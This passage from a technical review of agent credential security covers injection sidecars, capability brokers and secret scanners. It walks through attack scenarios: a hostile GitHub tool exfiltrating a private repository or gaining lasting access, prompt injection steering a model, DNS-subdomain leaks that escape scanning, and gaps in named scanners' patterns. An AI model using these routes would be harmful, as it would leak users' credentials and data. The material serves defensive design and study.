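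*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes such a design for nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company. An audit had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell configuration file, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. Every account on the machine could read another agent's configuration file, which contained all of that agent's credentials.

In Maiti's design, the agent sends model requests to localhost:8443/v1/messages. The sidecar adds the API key, forwards the request to api.anthropic.com and returns the answer. It also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. Kubernetes, which manages the containers, stores the keys as Secrets, and access rules keep the agent's container from reading them.

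The design doesn't remove every credential from the agent's reach. Maiti's network rules let the security audit agents contact Google Cloud's metadata service. The agents may be able to get a real access token there without going through the sidecar, unless the operator has blocked token requests or given the cloud account no permissions.

It is also unclear how thoroughly the sidecar was tested. The abstract describes the architecture as deployed and reports results from 90 days of operation. But the paper's history of the fleet covers three generations of virtual machine images and lists the Kubernetes design separately as the "target architecture". The 90-day results may therefore reflect the hardening of the virtual machines more than the sidecar.

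A sidecar only works with programs that let the user change the service's address. Most libraries for model providers do, but a script with api.github.com hardcoded would need editing. Operators also have to decide whose credential the sidecar uses. The *Credential injector* for Envoy, a widely used network proxy, authenticates the program behind the proxy and doesn't handle end users. If one agent serves ten people through such a sidecar, their requests all reach the service under the same account. IronClaw stores credentials per user, which avoids this problem if the host always looks up the right user.

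### Placeholder tokens

Some programs won't start without an API key. The host can give them a placeholder, a random string that looks like a key to the program but is recognised only by the proxy. bashkit, a sandbox for shell scripts, has a mode for injection and one for placeholders. In injection mode, the host adds the header and the script doesn't handle credentials. In placeholder mode, the script reads a placeholder from an environment variable and uses it as the key, and the host replaces it with the real key in the outgoing headers.

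The agent Hermes injects credentials on the host for programs in remote sandboxes, using a proxy that intercepts TLS traffic. According to Nous Research's *Egress proxy*, the sandbox "only ever holds opaque proxy tokens" while the real keys stay on the host. If a script prints its environment, it leaks a token that is useless to anyone who can't reach the proxy.

The feature is off by default, according to Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*. Once a user turns it on, Hermes won't start a Docker sandbox if the proxy isn't running. This default is sensible because the alternative setting puts the real credentials back into the sandbox when the proxy fails. The proxy reads the real keys from the host's environment, normally the same .env file Hermes has always used. Users can keep them in the password manager Bitwarden instead. With the default setting, code in the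 sandbox can't reach the keys, but other programs that run under the user's account can.

### Corvic's experiments

Few developers have published tests of credential injection. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues tested Corvic Security Vault on 27 September 2026 and reported the results in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026). They work for Corvic AI, which makes the product, and ran the tests in their own account. The code ran in Corvic's Python sandbox, so the tests didn't cover a Wasm boundary.

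Corvic calls each configured service a connector. The agent's code receives the connector's identifier, and the vault adds the credential to requests to the connector's domain. The researchers tested two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They defined the expected result of every probe in advance.

The positive control was a request that should succeed with a credential from the vault. The code requested the current user's account from GitHub without supplying a token, and GitHub returned the account. This control was needed because a sandbox with no network access would also have passed the tests for leaks.

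For the negative controls, the code contacted servers that should not get the credential. Three were echo services, which send back whatever they receive, and none of their replies contained an Authorization header or anything that looked like a token. The code also asked OpenAI for its list of models. OpenAI replied that authentication was missing, which suggests the vault hadn't sent it the GitHub token.

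The researchers used the remaining probes to look for credentials inside the sandbox. They found nothing suspicious in its 20 environment variables or in the file where Linux exposes them, and none of 12 common credential files existed. A request that the code had prepared for GitHub had no Authorization header, so the vault must have added it later, where the code couldn't read it. Requests to the metadata services of Google Cloud and Amazon timed out after six seconds.

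| Area | Probes | Result as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Credential tied to its domain | 5 | 5 |
| Environment variables | 2 | 2 |
| Credential files | 2 | 2 |
| No disclosure to other domains | 2 | 2 |
| Credential invisible to the calling code | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud metadata services | 2 | 2 |
| Authorised request works | 1 | 1 |

All 16 probes produced the expected results, but the FRED connector didn't work. FRED requires its key in a query parameter called api_key, and it rejected the request because the vault was misconfigured to send the key in the Authorization header. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately as a functional failure, since the credential hadn't leaked. IronClaw's manifests allow the same mistake. A correct manifest for FRED would have to put the key in the URL, where it can appear in logs and error messages.

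The failure weakens the evidence from the FRED experiment. Because no authenticated request succeeded, the experiment doesn't show that the vault added a credential to any request, so the clean replies from the three echo services prove little. The GitHub experiment is more convincing because its connector worked, but it used only two echo services and one unrelated API.

The search for credentials in the sandbox has a similar weakness, because it could miss a FRED key stored in a variable with a harmless name. The researchers looked for variable names that suggest a secret and for values with the prefixes of common tokens, but a FRED key is a string of 32 letters and digits without a prefix. In their study of skills, Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by planting fake credentials and searching for those exact values.

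Kenney and colleagues say their 16 probes are a functional check and can't support a general success rate. They didn't repeat the probes to measure variation, and they didn't test the vault under heavy load. They also didn't test redirects, DNS rebinding, token theft during an OAuth refresh, MCP sessions, browser tools or a destination that an attacker had taken over. They didn't verify the vault's encryption, key management, separation of customers, audit logs, administrative access or deletion of credentials. Tests for redirects and DNS rebinding would be good to add first, since both have already caused bugs in other agents' destination checks.

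## What a tool can do with a credential it cannot see

Credential injection keeps a tool from holding a credential, but the tool can still use it. In the Corvic experiments, sandboxed code fetched the user's GitHub account without holding the token. A hostile program could have sent the same request, and GitHub would have answered it.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026), an analysis of multi-agent systems, treats token theft and confused-deputy attacks as separate threats. In token theft, an attacker copies a bearer credential and replays it from somewhere else. In a confused-deputy attack, the attacker manipulates an agent into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

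Preventing theft matters because a stolen token works from any computer until it expires or the user revokes it. A tool that depends on the host to attach the token can use it only while the agent is running and within the tool's permission grant and rate limit. But within those limits, the tool can do whatever the token allows.

### Hardy's compiler

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so it had a "home files license", which let it write to any file there.

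The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the license, and had no way to specify which to use when it opened a file. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this. Forbidding writes to (SYSX)BILL would leave the other sensitive files unprotected, and forbidding writes to the whole directory would block users with a legitimate reason to write there.

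Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was capabilities. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing records could not pass a capability for them.

### The host and the tool as deputies

Suppose the user's GitHub token also covers a second private repository, acme/payroll. A contractor can read and comment on issues in acme/site but has no access to acme/payroll. Hardy's story then has two counterparts:

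| Hardy's story | Hostile tool | Misled model |
|---|---|---|
| The compiler | The host | The issue reader and the host |
| The user who names the file | The tool | The model, following the contractor's comment |
| The name (SYSX)BILL | A URL in acme/payroll | The repository name in the tool's arguments |
| The home files license | The GitHub token | The GitHub token |

IronClaw's permission grant works much like Tymshare's system call. The host checks the request against the tool's own authority and attaches the user's token only if that authority covers the request. If the grant covers only acme/site, a hostile issue-reading tool can't reach acme/payroll, even though the user's token allows access to it. If the grant covers all of api.github.com, the host attaches the token to requests for acme/payroll too, which is the same mistake the compiler made.

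A tool call doesn't show whose text prompted it, so the grant applies to the contractor's injected instruction just as it does to the user's own. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as an agent that accesses something for a user who lacks permission for it. For example, an employee might ask a company agent for everyone's salaries. IronClaw's per-user credentials address this case, but they don't stop the contractor's attack, because the user in that attack is allowed to read acme/payroll.

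### A wide token and a narrow one

Suppose the issue reader is malicious, the token can write to every repository the user can access, and the grant permits any request to api.github.com. The user asks about issue 42. The tool fetches it, requests a list of the user's repositories, reads a file in acme/payroll, and posts the contents as an issue in a public repository owned by the tool's author. The host attaches the token to all four requests, which are well within IronClaw's default burst limit of ten. The tool then returns the correct text of issue 42, so the user has no reason to be suspicious.

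Now suppose the user's token can only read issues in acme/site, and the grant permits only GET requests under /repos/acme/site/issues/. The request for issue 42 still works, but the host refuses the other three.

| What the hostile tool tries | Wide token and grant | Narrow token and grant |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the token | Fails | Fails |
| Read other issues in acme/site | Works | Works |
| Read the user's other private repositories | Works | Fails |
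| Change code | Works unless the repository's rules prevent it | Fails |
| Post private text where its author can read it | Works | Fails |
| Invite its author's account to a private repository | Works if the user administers the repository | Fails |
| Return an injected instruction to the model | Works | Works |

A tool can sometimes turn temporary use of a credential into lasting access. Once the author accepts the invitation, they can read the repository from their own account, even after the user revokes the token.

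The tool with the narrow token and grant would need a channel other than GitHub to send confidential issues from acme/site to the tool's author. For example, its output could include an instruction that makes the model email the issues to the author.

### The cost of narrower tokens

The token's scope and the permission grant protect against different failures. The host enforces the grant, so a bug in its path check could let a tool reach acme/payroll. GitHub enforces the token's scope, so that limit still applies if the host has a bug or a tool escapes the sandbox and steals the token. An agent should therefore use a narrow token even if its host already checks every path.

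The drawback of limiting a credential's permissions is mostly extra work for the user. GitHub lets users limit a token to selected repositories and permissions, but someone has to choose them, renew the token and replace it when a tool needs something new. Kenney and colleagues rated the risk from over-privileged connectors as barely lower with their vault than without it, and they recommend separate identities for reading and writing. IronClaw allows this, because the manifests for the issue reader and a tool that posts comments can specify different tokens. Some services offer only one kind of key, with access to the whole account, so only the grant can limit what a tool does with it.

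### Short-lived and audience-bound tokens

A short-lived token limits the damage if a copy leaks from the host, a log or a server's reply. It does little against a hostile tool that never had a copy. If the host gets a new token whenever the old one expires, the tool can keep making authenticated requests.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tests a related limit. The AgentCap authorization layer gives an agent a signed token for each permitted tool call, and the paper compares it with a version that restricts only how long a permission lasts and how many calls it allows. In a scenario with three malicious calls, the simpler version let eight calls through before the allowance ran out. The full system blocked all three malicious calls and still completed the intended task.

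An audience-bound token names the service it is for, and other services should refuse it, but this works only if each service checks the audience. Audience binding is useful when a token passes through an intermediary such as an MCP server, which could otherwise try it on other services. It adds little in the GitHub example, because only GitHub accepts the user's GitHub token.

### CapSeal's broker

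A host can also restrict the content of a request. In April 2026, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, described a broker that holds the credentials in a separate process and performs actions for the agent. They communicate through a Unix domain socket, a local connection on which the operating system identifies the calling process, so the agent can't pretend to be another program. An action has six steps:

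1. The agent registers a session with the broker.
2. It requests a capability for a particular purpose, such as POST requests to one path at api.example.com.
3. The broker's policy engine grants the request, refuses it or demands further approval.
4. The agent receives a handle for the capability and uses it to submit the content of a request.
5. The broker checks the request, adds the credential and performs the action.
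6. The broker can produce a proof of the action from a log designed to reveal tampering.

For web requests, the capability fixes the method, domain and path, and limits the headers and body size. The broker rejects authorization headers supplied by the agent, which also prevents a hostile tool from using its author's account on a permitted service. It then checks the body against a schema, a description of the fields the request may contain. A schema for creating GitHub issues could allow a title and text but reject labels and assignees. IronClaw's destination check doesn't cover the body.

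Schemas take work to write, and developers have to update them when a service changes its interface. A tool also can't use a new field until someone adds it to the schema.

CapSeal is stricter with SSH, the standard protocol for running commands on remote machines. Programs often use SSH agent forwarding, which gives them a socket for requesting signatures from the user's key. A hostile program with this socket could log in to any server that accepts the key. CapSeal's broker instead runs the command itself, so workflows that depend on forwarding have to change. The capability specifies the server, the user account and the permitted start of the command, and it limits the number of arguments and the size of the output. It also specifies the server's public key, so the connection fails if another machine answers under the same name.

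Each handle works only in the session the broker issued it for. Every call includes a rising sequence number, a random value used only once and a timestamp, so an attacker who intercepts a call can't replay it. But a misled model can still make a new call in its own session.

Jin and colleagues set four security goals:

- The agent never gets the secret or anything equivalent to it, such as a reusable session token.
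- Every call stays within its capability.
- Nobody can reuse a call in another session.
- The log records every security-relevant event in a form that reveals tampering.

These goals depend on the broker working correctly, the operating system keeping processes apart, and the attacker not having administrator rights on the machine. Process separation is an advantage over IronClaw, whose tools share the host's process.

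The CapSeal paper includes results, even though its abstract presents the evaluation as a plan. It compares CapSeal with two baselines that give the agent the secret directly.

| Outcome | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| API key appears in the agent's output | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key appears in the agent's output | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorized web request or SSH command succeeds | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate action succeeds | 100% | 100% |

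Only the first row shows a benefit. The tests used scripts and fixed prompts, so the 100% doesn't show how often a real agent would reveal its key. The third row is no evidence that CapSeal prevents misuse, because the unauthorized actions also failed without it, perhaps because the test servers refused them. CapSeal added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a local web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command, so speed is no reason to avoid this kind of check.

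### When a valid request has the wrong values

A request can match its schema and still be harmful. For example, a payment to an attacker has the same fields as a payment to a supplier.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines the public code of three agent toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are permitted. In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain carried out a model's request to change the payout account to acct_ATTACKER_999.

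Mellafe Zuvic's control, ScopeGate, compares such values with a list written by the operator. None of 48 prepared bypass attempts succeeded. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number"), because the code checked whether the amount was greater than the limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN.

Like a manifest, the list must not come from the model. A fixed list works well for a merchant with one payout account but is less practical for someone who often pays new suppliers.

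AgentCap instead checks where a value came from. An operator marks sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and AgentCap rejects any value for them that appears only in untrusted content. If the repository name were a protected argument, AgentCap would block a read of acme/payroll when only the contractor's comment mentioned it. Protecting the issue number too could prevent useful work. If someone writes in issue 42 that it duplicates issue 17, the agent couldn't look up issue 17 unless the user had mentioned it.

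Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a collection of agent tasks with and without prompt injections. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attacks succeeded in 33.23% of 949 cases without AgentCap and in none with it. AgentCap also lowered the completion rate for tasks without an attack by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, it reduced the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09%. Some of the attacks that still succeeded only required the model to write certain text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't cover.

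These are good results, but each comes from a single run. The researchers also had the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote the policies. An operator who can't predict the users' tasks would probably block more legitimate calls or miss more attacks.

### Approving single actions

Some attacks need no unusual destination or recipient. If an agent is allowed to post comments in a public repository, a misled model can put confidential text in a comment, and the request looks like any other comment request unless someone reads the text.

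*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) proves that permissions alone can't prevent secrets from leaking. A monitor that ignores a message's content and size can't distinguish a harmless message from a secret one with the same sender, purpose, data labels and destination. If it permits the harmless message to a destination that outsiders can read, it must also permit the secret one.

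The researchers' own monitor reduced leaks from 38 of 45 attacked workflows to 9. All nine were in code review, where outsiders could read the comments. In a separate test, a filter that blocked every message containing the secret prevented all leaks but refused four of five legitimate actions. When the researchers added one unnecessary external destination to the grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under the narrow grant.

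A person can judge whether a message should be public, but only if the host shows them the actual destination and the full text, not the model's description. The host also has to tie the approval to that exact request, or a hostile tool could change the text afterwards.

Asking for approval takes up the user's time. An agent that needs approval can't finish its work overnight, and frequent prompts make users less attentive, as frequent permission requests do. It makes sense to ask only about actions that are hard to undo. Kenney and colleagues list deletions, transfers and external publication among these. A prompt before every read of an issue would interrupt the user constantly and prevent little harm.

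### Revocation when the task ends

Credential injection makes it easy to withdraw a tool's access. Since the tool has no copy of the token, the host can stop attaching it to the tool's requests without revoking it at GitHub or affecting other tools. But a grant in IronClaw 0.24.0 normally outlasts the task, so the issue reader can still access acme/site after it has answered the question about issue 42.

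*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, June 2026) examines this problem in coding agents. The paper's system, Portico, controls which files and actions an agent can use at each stage of a task. A task contract lists the initial permissions, further permissions the model may request and the events that end them.

In the main example given for Portico, an agent has to pass a timeout setting from one source file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its test. When it requests access to the second file, Portico issues a temporary handle. Once the tests pass, Portico removes the handle from the agent's options and rejects any attempt to reuse it. The model can't extend its access by claiming that it needs more time, because Portico relies only on trusted events, such as a test run that Portico started.

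To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same points but never revoked them. The main experiments used the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B.

| Test | Portico | Without revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent could reread a file after its access should have ended | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Forbidden write with an old handle succeeded in a scripted test | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
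| Forbidden file, Git or network action succeeded with a live model | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

This clean split is expected from the design, and Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a conformance check. The tests show that revocation works as intended, but they don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions in practice.

On coding tasks that often required additional access, Portico completed fewer runs than a fixed allowlist did, 161 of 185 compared with 180. With only the initial permissions and no way to request more, the success rate was 21%.

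Santos-Grueiro also tested 14 tasks in real Python projects, including Flask and Requests. Every system completed all of them without a forbidden action, so the tests show that Portico works on real projects but not that it improves safety there. In a supplementary test, agents completed 31 of 42 runs with Portico and all 42 without revocation. Some contracts ended access too early or provided no way to renew it, and some models didn't ask for it again. Developers also have to write the contracts, and the study didn't measure how long that takes.

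Text already in the model's context stays there after the host revokes access. If the host withdraws access to acme/site after the question about issue 42, a later injected instruction can still make the model pass the issue's text to another tool.

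## Scanning requests and responses for secrets

Credential injection keeps the GitHub token out of the request that the issue reader writes. But GitHub's reply could still contain the token, and other secrets can reach the tool or the model by routes that injection doesn't cover. The host therefore searches the text that passes through it for anything that looks like a credential.

### The three scan points

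The first scan covers the request's URL, headers and body before the host adds the token, so the host's own credential doesn't trigger it. The tool shouldn't have any credentials at this point. If a colleague has pasted an Amazon key into issue 42, the scan can stop a tool from passing on the key when it sends the thread to a translation service. The scan also finds keys that the tool's author wrote into the code, so a tool may stop working because its author was careless, even if they were honest.

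The second scan covers the server's reply before the tool receives it. The third covers the tool's output before the model reads it, because a tool can get secrets without a web request, for example from a workspace file or another tool. The third scan matters most for MCP servers and containers with encrypted tunnels, because the host can't read their web traffic and can only search what they return.

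IronClaw also scans the user's messages and rejects any that seem to contain a secret, such as a pasted key, before the model sees them. ZeptoClaw, a small personal assistant written in Rust, scans the arguments of each tool call as well as the result, so it can catch a key that the model is about to pass to a tool.

The order of the checks can matter. The comment at the top of clawbox's *proxy.rs* puts the leak scan before the check for private addresses, but the code looks up the domain in DNS before the scan. If the allowlist permits every domain, a tool can put a secret into a subdomain of a domain its author controls. The DNS query carries the secret to the author's DNS server before the scan refuses the request.

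### A reply that contains the token

An echo service like those in Corvic's experiments reflects credentials by design, and a misconfigured server may do so by printing the request headers on an error page. Suppose GitHub's interface had a debugging page of this kind and the issue reader requested it. The host would attach the token as usual, and the reply would look like this:

```json
{
  "headers": {
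    "User-Agent": "issue-reader",
    "Authorization": "Bearer ghp_exampletoken"
  }
}
```

Without the second scan, the http-request function would return this text, including the token, to the tool. The destination check can't prevent this, because the request went to a permitted server. Even a non-malicious tool might include the error page in its output, where the model would read the token.

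Servers can also repeat a credential in the reply's headers. clawbox scans the body first, and scans the headers only if it finds nothing in the body. Otherwise it redacts the body and returns the reply. If a server repeats the token in both places, the copy in the header would therefore get through intact. The fix is to scan the headers before returning the reply.

### Finding prefixes in one pass

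Many services start their tokens with a fixed prefix, such as ghp_ for GitHub's personal access tokens. Searching the text for each prefix in turn takes longer with every prefix added. The Aho-Corasick algorithm, published in 1975, searches for all of them at once. IronClaw uses it for this reason, according to its documentation.

The algorithm first arranges the prefixes in a trie, a tree in which each step down adds one character. In Dutta's example on the website of Truffle Security, a secret-scanning company, the words HE and HERS share the nodes for H and E, and a mark at HE shows that a word ends there.

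It then adds failure links, so the scanner doesn't have to go back in the text when a match fails. Each link leads from a node to the node for the longest ending of the matched text that is also the start of some prefix. With the prefixes ghp_, ghs_ and sk-, for example, the failure link from ghs leads to s, because the last character read could also be the start of sk-.

Here is the search through the text "ghsk-a":

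| Character | Node afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| g | g | Start of ghp_ and ghs_ |
| h | gh | Both prefixes continue |
| s | ghs | Only ghs_ continues |
| k | sk | No prefix starts with ghsk, so the scanner follows the failure link to s and adds k |
| - | sk- | Match for sk- |
| a | Root | No prefix continues or starts here |

Each character moves the scanner at most one level down the trie, and each failure link moves it at least one level up, so it can't follow more failure links than it reads characters. Scanning n characters therefore takes at most about 2n steps, plus the time to report matches, regardless of the number of prefixes. Building the trie and its links takes time proportional to the combined length of the prefixes, according to the library documentation hosted by Servo, a browser engine project.

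A prefix alone is weak evidence of a secret, so a scanner should confirm each match with a regular expression, a formula that describes a text pattern. For example, `ghp_[a-zA-Z0-9]{36}` requires 36 letters or digits after the prefix. aa_core's *scanner.rs*, part of a Rust library for agent gateways, skips this step. It searches for 18 fixed strings and treats everything from the match to the next space or delimiter as the secret. One of the strings is `sk-`, the prefix of OpenAI's keys, so if a comment in issue 42 mentions a "risk-based" approach, the scanner changes "risk-based" to "ri[REDACTED:OpenAiKey]".

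After a confirmed match, the scanner blocks the whole text, redacts the match or only logs a warning, depending on the rule.

### Formats, stored secrets and entropy

A scanner can use prefixes and regular expressions to find credentials by their format. This works for secrets the host has never seen, such as the Amazon key in issue 42, but only if someone has written a rule for the format. The FRED keys from Corvic's experiment have no prefix, so detecting them would require one of the following methods.

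The host can also compare the text with its stored secrets. clawbox's tests register a known secret and confirm that the proxy refuses a request containing it. This exact comparison works for secrets of any format and rarely raises a false alarm, unless the secret is a short password like "admin" that also occurs in ordinary text.

Searching every reply for all of a user's stored secrets would require the host to keep them all decrypted in memory, whereas IronClaw otherwise erases each one after use. An easy compromise for detecting reflection is to keep only the token the host has just decrypted for the request, and search the reply for it. IronClaw's documentation lists exact matching alongside regular expressions, but it doesn't specify whether the detector compares text with the stored secrets or only with fixed strings.

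The third method looks for strings that seem random. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a string uses its characters:

```text
H = − Σ p(c) · log2 p(c)
```

Here p(c) is the fraction of the string's characters that are c. A string of one repeated letter has an entropy of 0, and a string whose characters are all different has the highest entropy possible for its length. aa_core reports strings of 20 to 64 bytes with an entropy above 4.5 bits per character. The full URL of issue 42 has an entropy of about 4.0, so it is not reported.

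However, this threshold excludes every string shorter than 23 characters. For example, a string of 20 different characters has an entropy of log2 20, or 4.32 bits. The threshold also excludes hexadecimal strings, which use only 16 different characters and so never exceed 4 bits. A random string of 32 lower-case letters and digits, like a FRED key, averages about 4.3 bits, so the test would miss most such keys. A lower threshold would find more keys but would also report more identifiers and file names.

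aa_core also splits the text only at spaces and line breaks for this test. Many servers send JSON without any, so the entire reply counts as one string, which is usually longer than 64 bytes and therefore skipped.

| Method | Finds a secret the host hasn't stored | Finds an unknown format | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format patterns | Yes | No | Some, depending on the rule |
| Comparison with stored secrets | No | Yes | Almost none |
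| Entropy test | Yes | Sometimes | Many with a low threshold |

A host can combine all three. Exact comparison is the best defence against reflection, while format patterns are better at finding secrets that other people have left in issues and files.

### ZeptoClaw's fifteen patterns

RustyClaw's *Module security* credits IronClaw's detector as the inspiration for RustyClaw's request scanning and use of Aho-Corasick. ZeptoClaw's simpler detector shows what format patterns can and can't do.

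ZeptoClaw 0.8.1 has no Aho-Corasick stage and runs each of its 15 regular expressions over the whole text in turn. This is fast enough for short tool output but becomes slow with hundreds of rules.

| Action | Patterns |
|---|---|
| Block | Headers of private keys |
| Redact | Anthropic and OpenAI keys, Amazon access keys, two kinds of GitHub token, two kinds of Stripe key, Google API keys, two kinds of Slack token, anything after "Bearer" |
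| Warn | Authorization headers, long hexadecimal strings, JSON Web Tokens (a common format for login tokens) |

The action is generally stricter when the matched text is more likely to be a secret. A private key header is hard to mistake for anything else, while a long hexadecimal string is usually a checksum.

Redaction keeps the first and last four characters, so a GitHub token becomes "ghp_***" followed by its last four characters. A user can then tell which token leaked. The 32 hidden characters are far too many to guess.

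In the reflected reply above, a real token would match twice, because it has the GitHub format and follows the word "Bearer". The second pattern is useful for services whose tokens have no recognisable format, since it matches any string of at least 20 permitted characters after "Bearer". It wouldn't have caught FRED's key, which goes into the URL.

The patterns have several gaps:

- The OpenAI pattern requires 20 letters or digits directly after "sk-". A key that starts with "sk-proj-" has a hyphen after four letters, so it doesn't match.
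- Neither GitHub pattern covers tokens that start with ghs_, which GitHub issues to apps.
- The pattern for Authorization headers expects a colon directly after the word "Authorization". In JSON a quotation mark comes first, so the pattern can't match a reflected header in that form.
- The pattern called high_entropy_hex doesn't measure entropy. It matches any 64 hexadecimal characters, and ZeptoClaw's own test uses the letter a 64 times.

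The detector's redaction function leaves a private key unchanged because the action for private keys is to block, so the code that calls the detector has to reject the text itself. Each detection record also contains the full secret, so logging the record for debugging puts the secret into the log. aa_core, by contrast, stores only a label and the position.

### Ordinary misses and how to avoid them

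A scanner can miss a credential even if nobody is trying to hide it. (Hostile tools can hide one deliberately, which is a harder problem.)

#### Another encoding

If a GitHub tool uses basic authentication and a server repeats the Authorization header in its response, none of ZeptoClaw's patterns match the Base64 text, because the word after "Authorization" is "Basic" and the encoding has changed the token's prefix.

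aa_core would probably miss it by one character. For the user alice, the encoded value is exactly 64 characters long, which is the limit for the entropy test. In a JSON reply the closing quotation mark counts as part of the string and makes it 65.

One solution is to search for the encoded form as well. This is more complicated than encoding the token once, because Base64 turns each group of three bytes into four characters. The result depends on where the token falls within the groups:

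| Text before the token | How ghp_ appears in the encoded text |
|---|---|
| `alice:` | `Z2hwX` |
| `bob:` | `docF` |
| `erin:` | `naHBf` |

A scanner that searches only for the Base64 form of the token on its own would find alice's token but miss bob's and erin's. A general scanner must search for all three forms, leaving out the characters at each end that depend on the neighbouring text. Reflection is easier to detect because the host built the header and can search the reply for that exact value.

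The other solution is to decode text before scanning it. pleno-dlp, a scanner for files and other sources, decodes Base64, percent codes and hexadecimal strings of at least 40 characters. clawbox also decodes URL encoding, including text encoded twice, and two variants of Base64. Much of the Base64 on the internet is images or encrypted data, which decodes to unreadable bytes. GitGuardian's *Base64 Generic high entropy secret* describes a detector that considers only Base64 text that decodes to readable characters.

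#### Compressed data

Servers often compress replies with gzip, and a credential in compressed data has no recognisable prefix. HTTP clients can decompress these replies automatically, but the host must make sure this happens before the scan. clawbox converts the body to text before scanning it and replaces invalid bytes. If its client hasn't decompressed the body, this conversion corrupts it, so the tool gets a useless reply but probably not the secret.

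pleno-dlp opens downloaded zip and tar files to scan their contents, including archives inside other archives, up to four levels deep by default. The limit is necessary because a small archive can unpack into an enormous amount of data.

Some scanners save time by not checking the whole reply. synapse_pingora's *scanner.rs*, which scans server replies, ignores binary content types and stops at a configurable depth. This is sensible for a busy web server that checks for accidental disclosures. An agent's host could instead refuse any reply that it can't scan completely, at least when the request carried a credential, though this would prevent some downloads.

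#### A credential split between chunks

Long replies arrive in chunks. If a secret token is split across two chunks, a scanner that examines each chunk separately misses it.

The simplest solution is to collect the whole reply before scanning it. By default, clawbox collects up to 10 MB and drops the rest. IronClaw's http-request function returns the body to the tool as a single value, so the host can also scan it whole.

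Waiting for the whole text is a bigger drawback when an agent streams the model's answer. The scanner can instead hold back the end of each chunk as an overlap and scan it again with the next one. For 40-character GitHub tokens, it holds back the last 39 characters, so that the start of a token isn't released before the rest arrives. If a pattern has no maximum length, like ZeptoClaw's patterns for Slack tokens, no fixed overlap is always enough, so the scanner has to hold back a possible match until it ends.

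The aho-corasick library for Rust can search and replace in streams, which solves this problem for fixed strings but not for the regular expressions that confirm a match.

#### A newly issued token

When a tool exchanges a key for a session token, the reply contains a new credential. The host hasn't stored it, so exact comparison can't find it, and a small service may use a format that no pattern covers. ZeptoClaw's scan would miss even GitHub's app tokens unless the word "Bearer" came before them.

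The best solution is for the host to make the exchange itself, store the new token and add it to the list for exact comparison. The tool then never needs to see the reply. For services where this isn't possible, the host could redact fields with names like access_token whatever their value, but this would break any tool that relies on the session token.

### How accurate secret scanners are

ZeptoClaw's tests check that each pattern matches an example and that one harmless sentence passes. They don't measure how often the scanner is wrong on real traffic. The best-known measurements of secret scanners tested them on source code and are now several years old.

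In 2023, Setu Kumar Basak and colleagues published SecretBench, a benchmark of 97,479 candidate secrets from 818 public GitHub repositories. They judged 15,084 of the candidates to be real secrets. In *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (2023), they then tested nine scanners against a benchmark. They measured precision, the share of a scanner's reports that were real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that it reported.

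Of the nine scanners, Gitleaks, which is open source, had the highest recall, at 88%, but a precision of only 46%. GitHub's scanner had the highest precision, at 75%, but its recall was not among the top three, which ranged from 52% to 88%.

These figures are too old to be a guide to current products. Bifrost is a commercial gateway for LLM requests, and its *Secrets Detection* documentation describes a scanner with 222 rules from Gitleaks 8.30.1, a later version. The figures also come from source code, which differs from web traffic. About 15% of SecretBench's candidates were real secrets, and that share must be far lower among the replies an agent receives.

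### When leaks are rare

A scanner's precision depends heavily on the share of scanned messages that contain real secrets. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's agents receive 100,000 replies a month, 10 of which contain a credential. The scanner detects 90% of the leaks and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the harmless replies.

| Replies | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with a credential | 9 | 1 |
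| 99,990 without one | 500 | 99,490 |

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are real, a precision of 1.8%. A person reviewing them would see more than 50 false alarms for each leak and would probably stop reading them carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could raise a false alarm on at most about one in 11,000 harmless replies.

Some harmless text regularly triggers alarms. Rust projects have a file that lists a SHA-256 checksum, 64 hexadecimal characters long, for most of the packages they use. If someone pastes this file into an issue, ZeptoClaw logs a warning for every checksum. ZeptoClaw and aa_core both report AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE, a sample key from Amazon's documentation.

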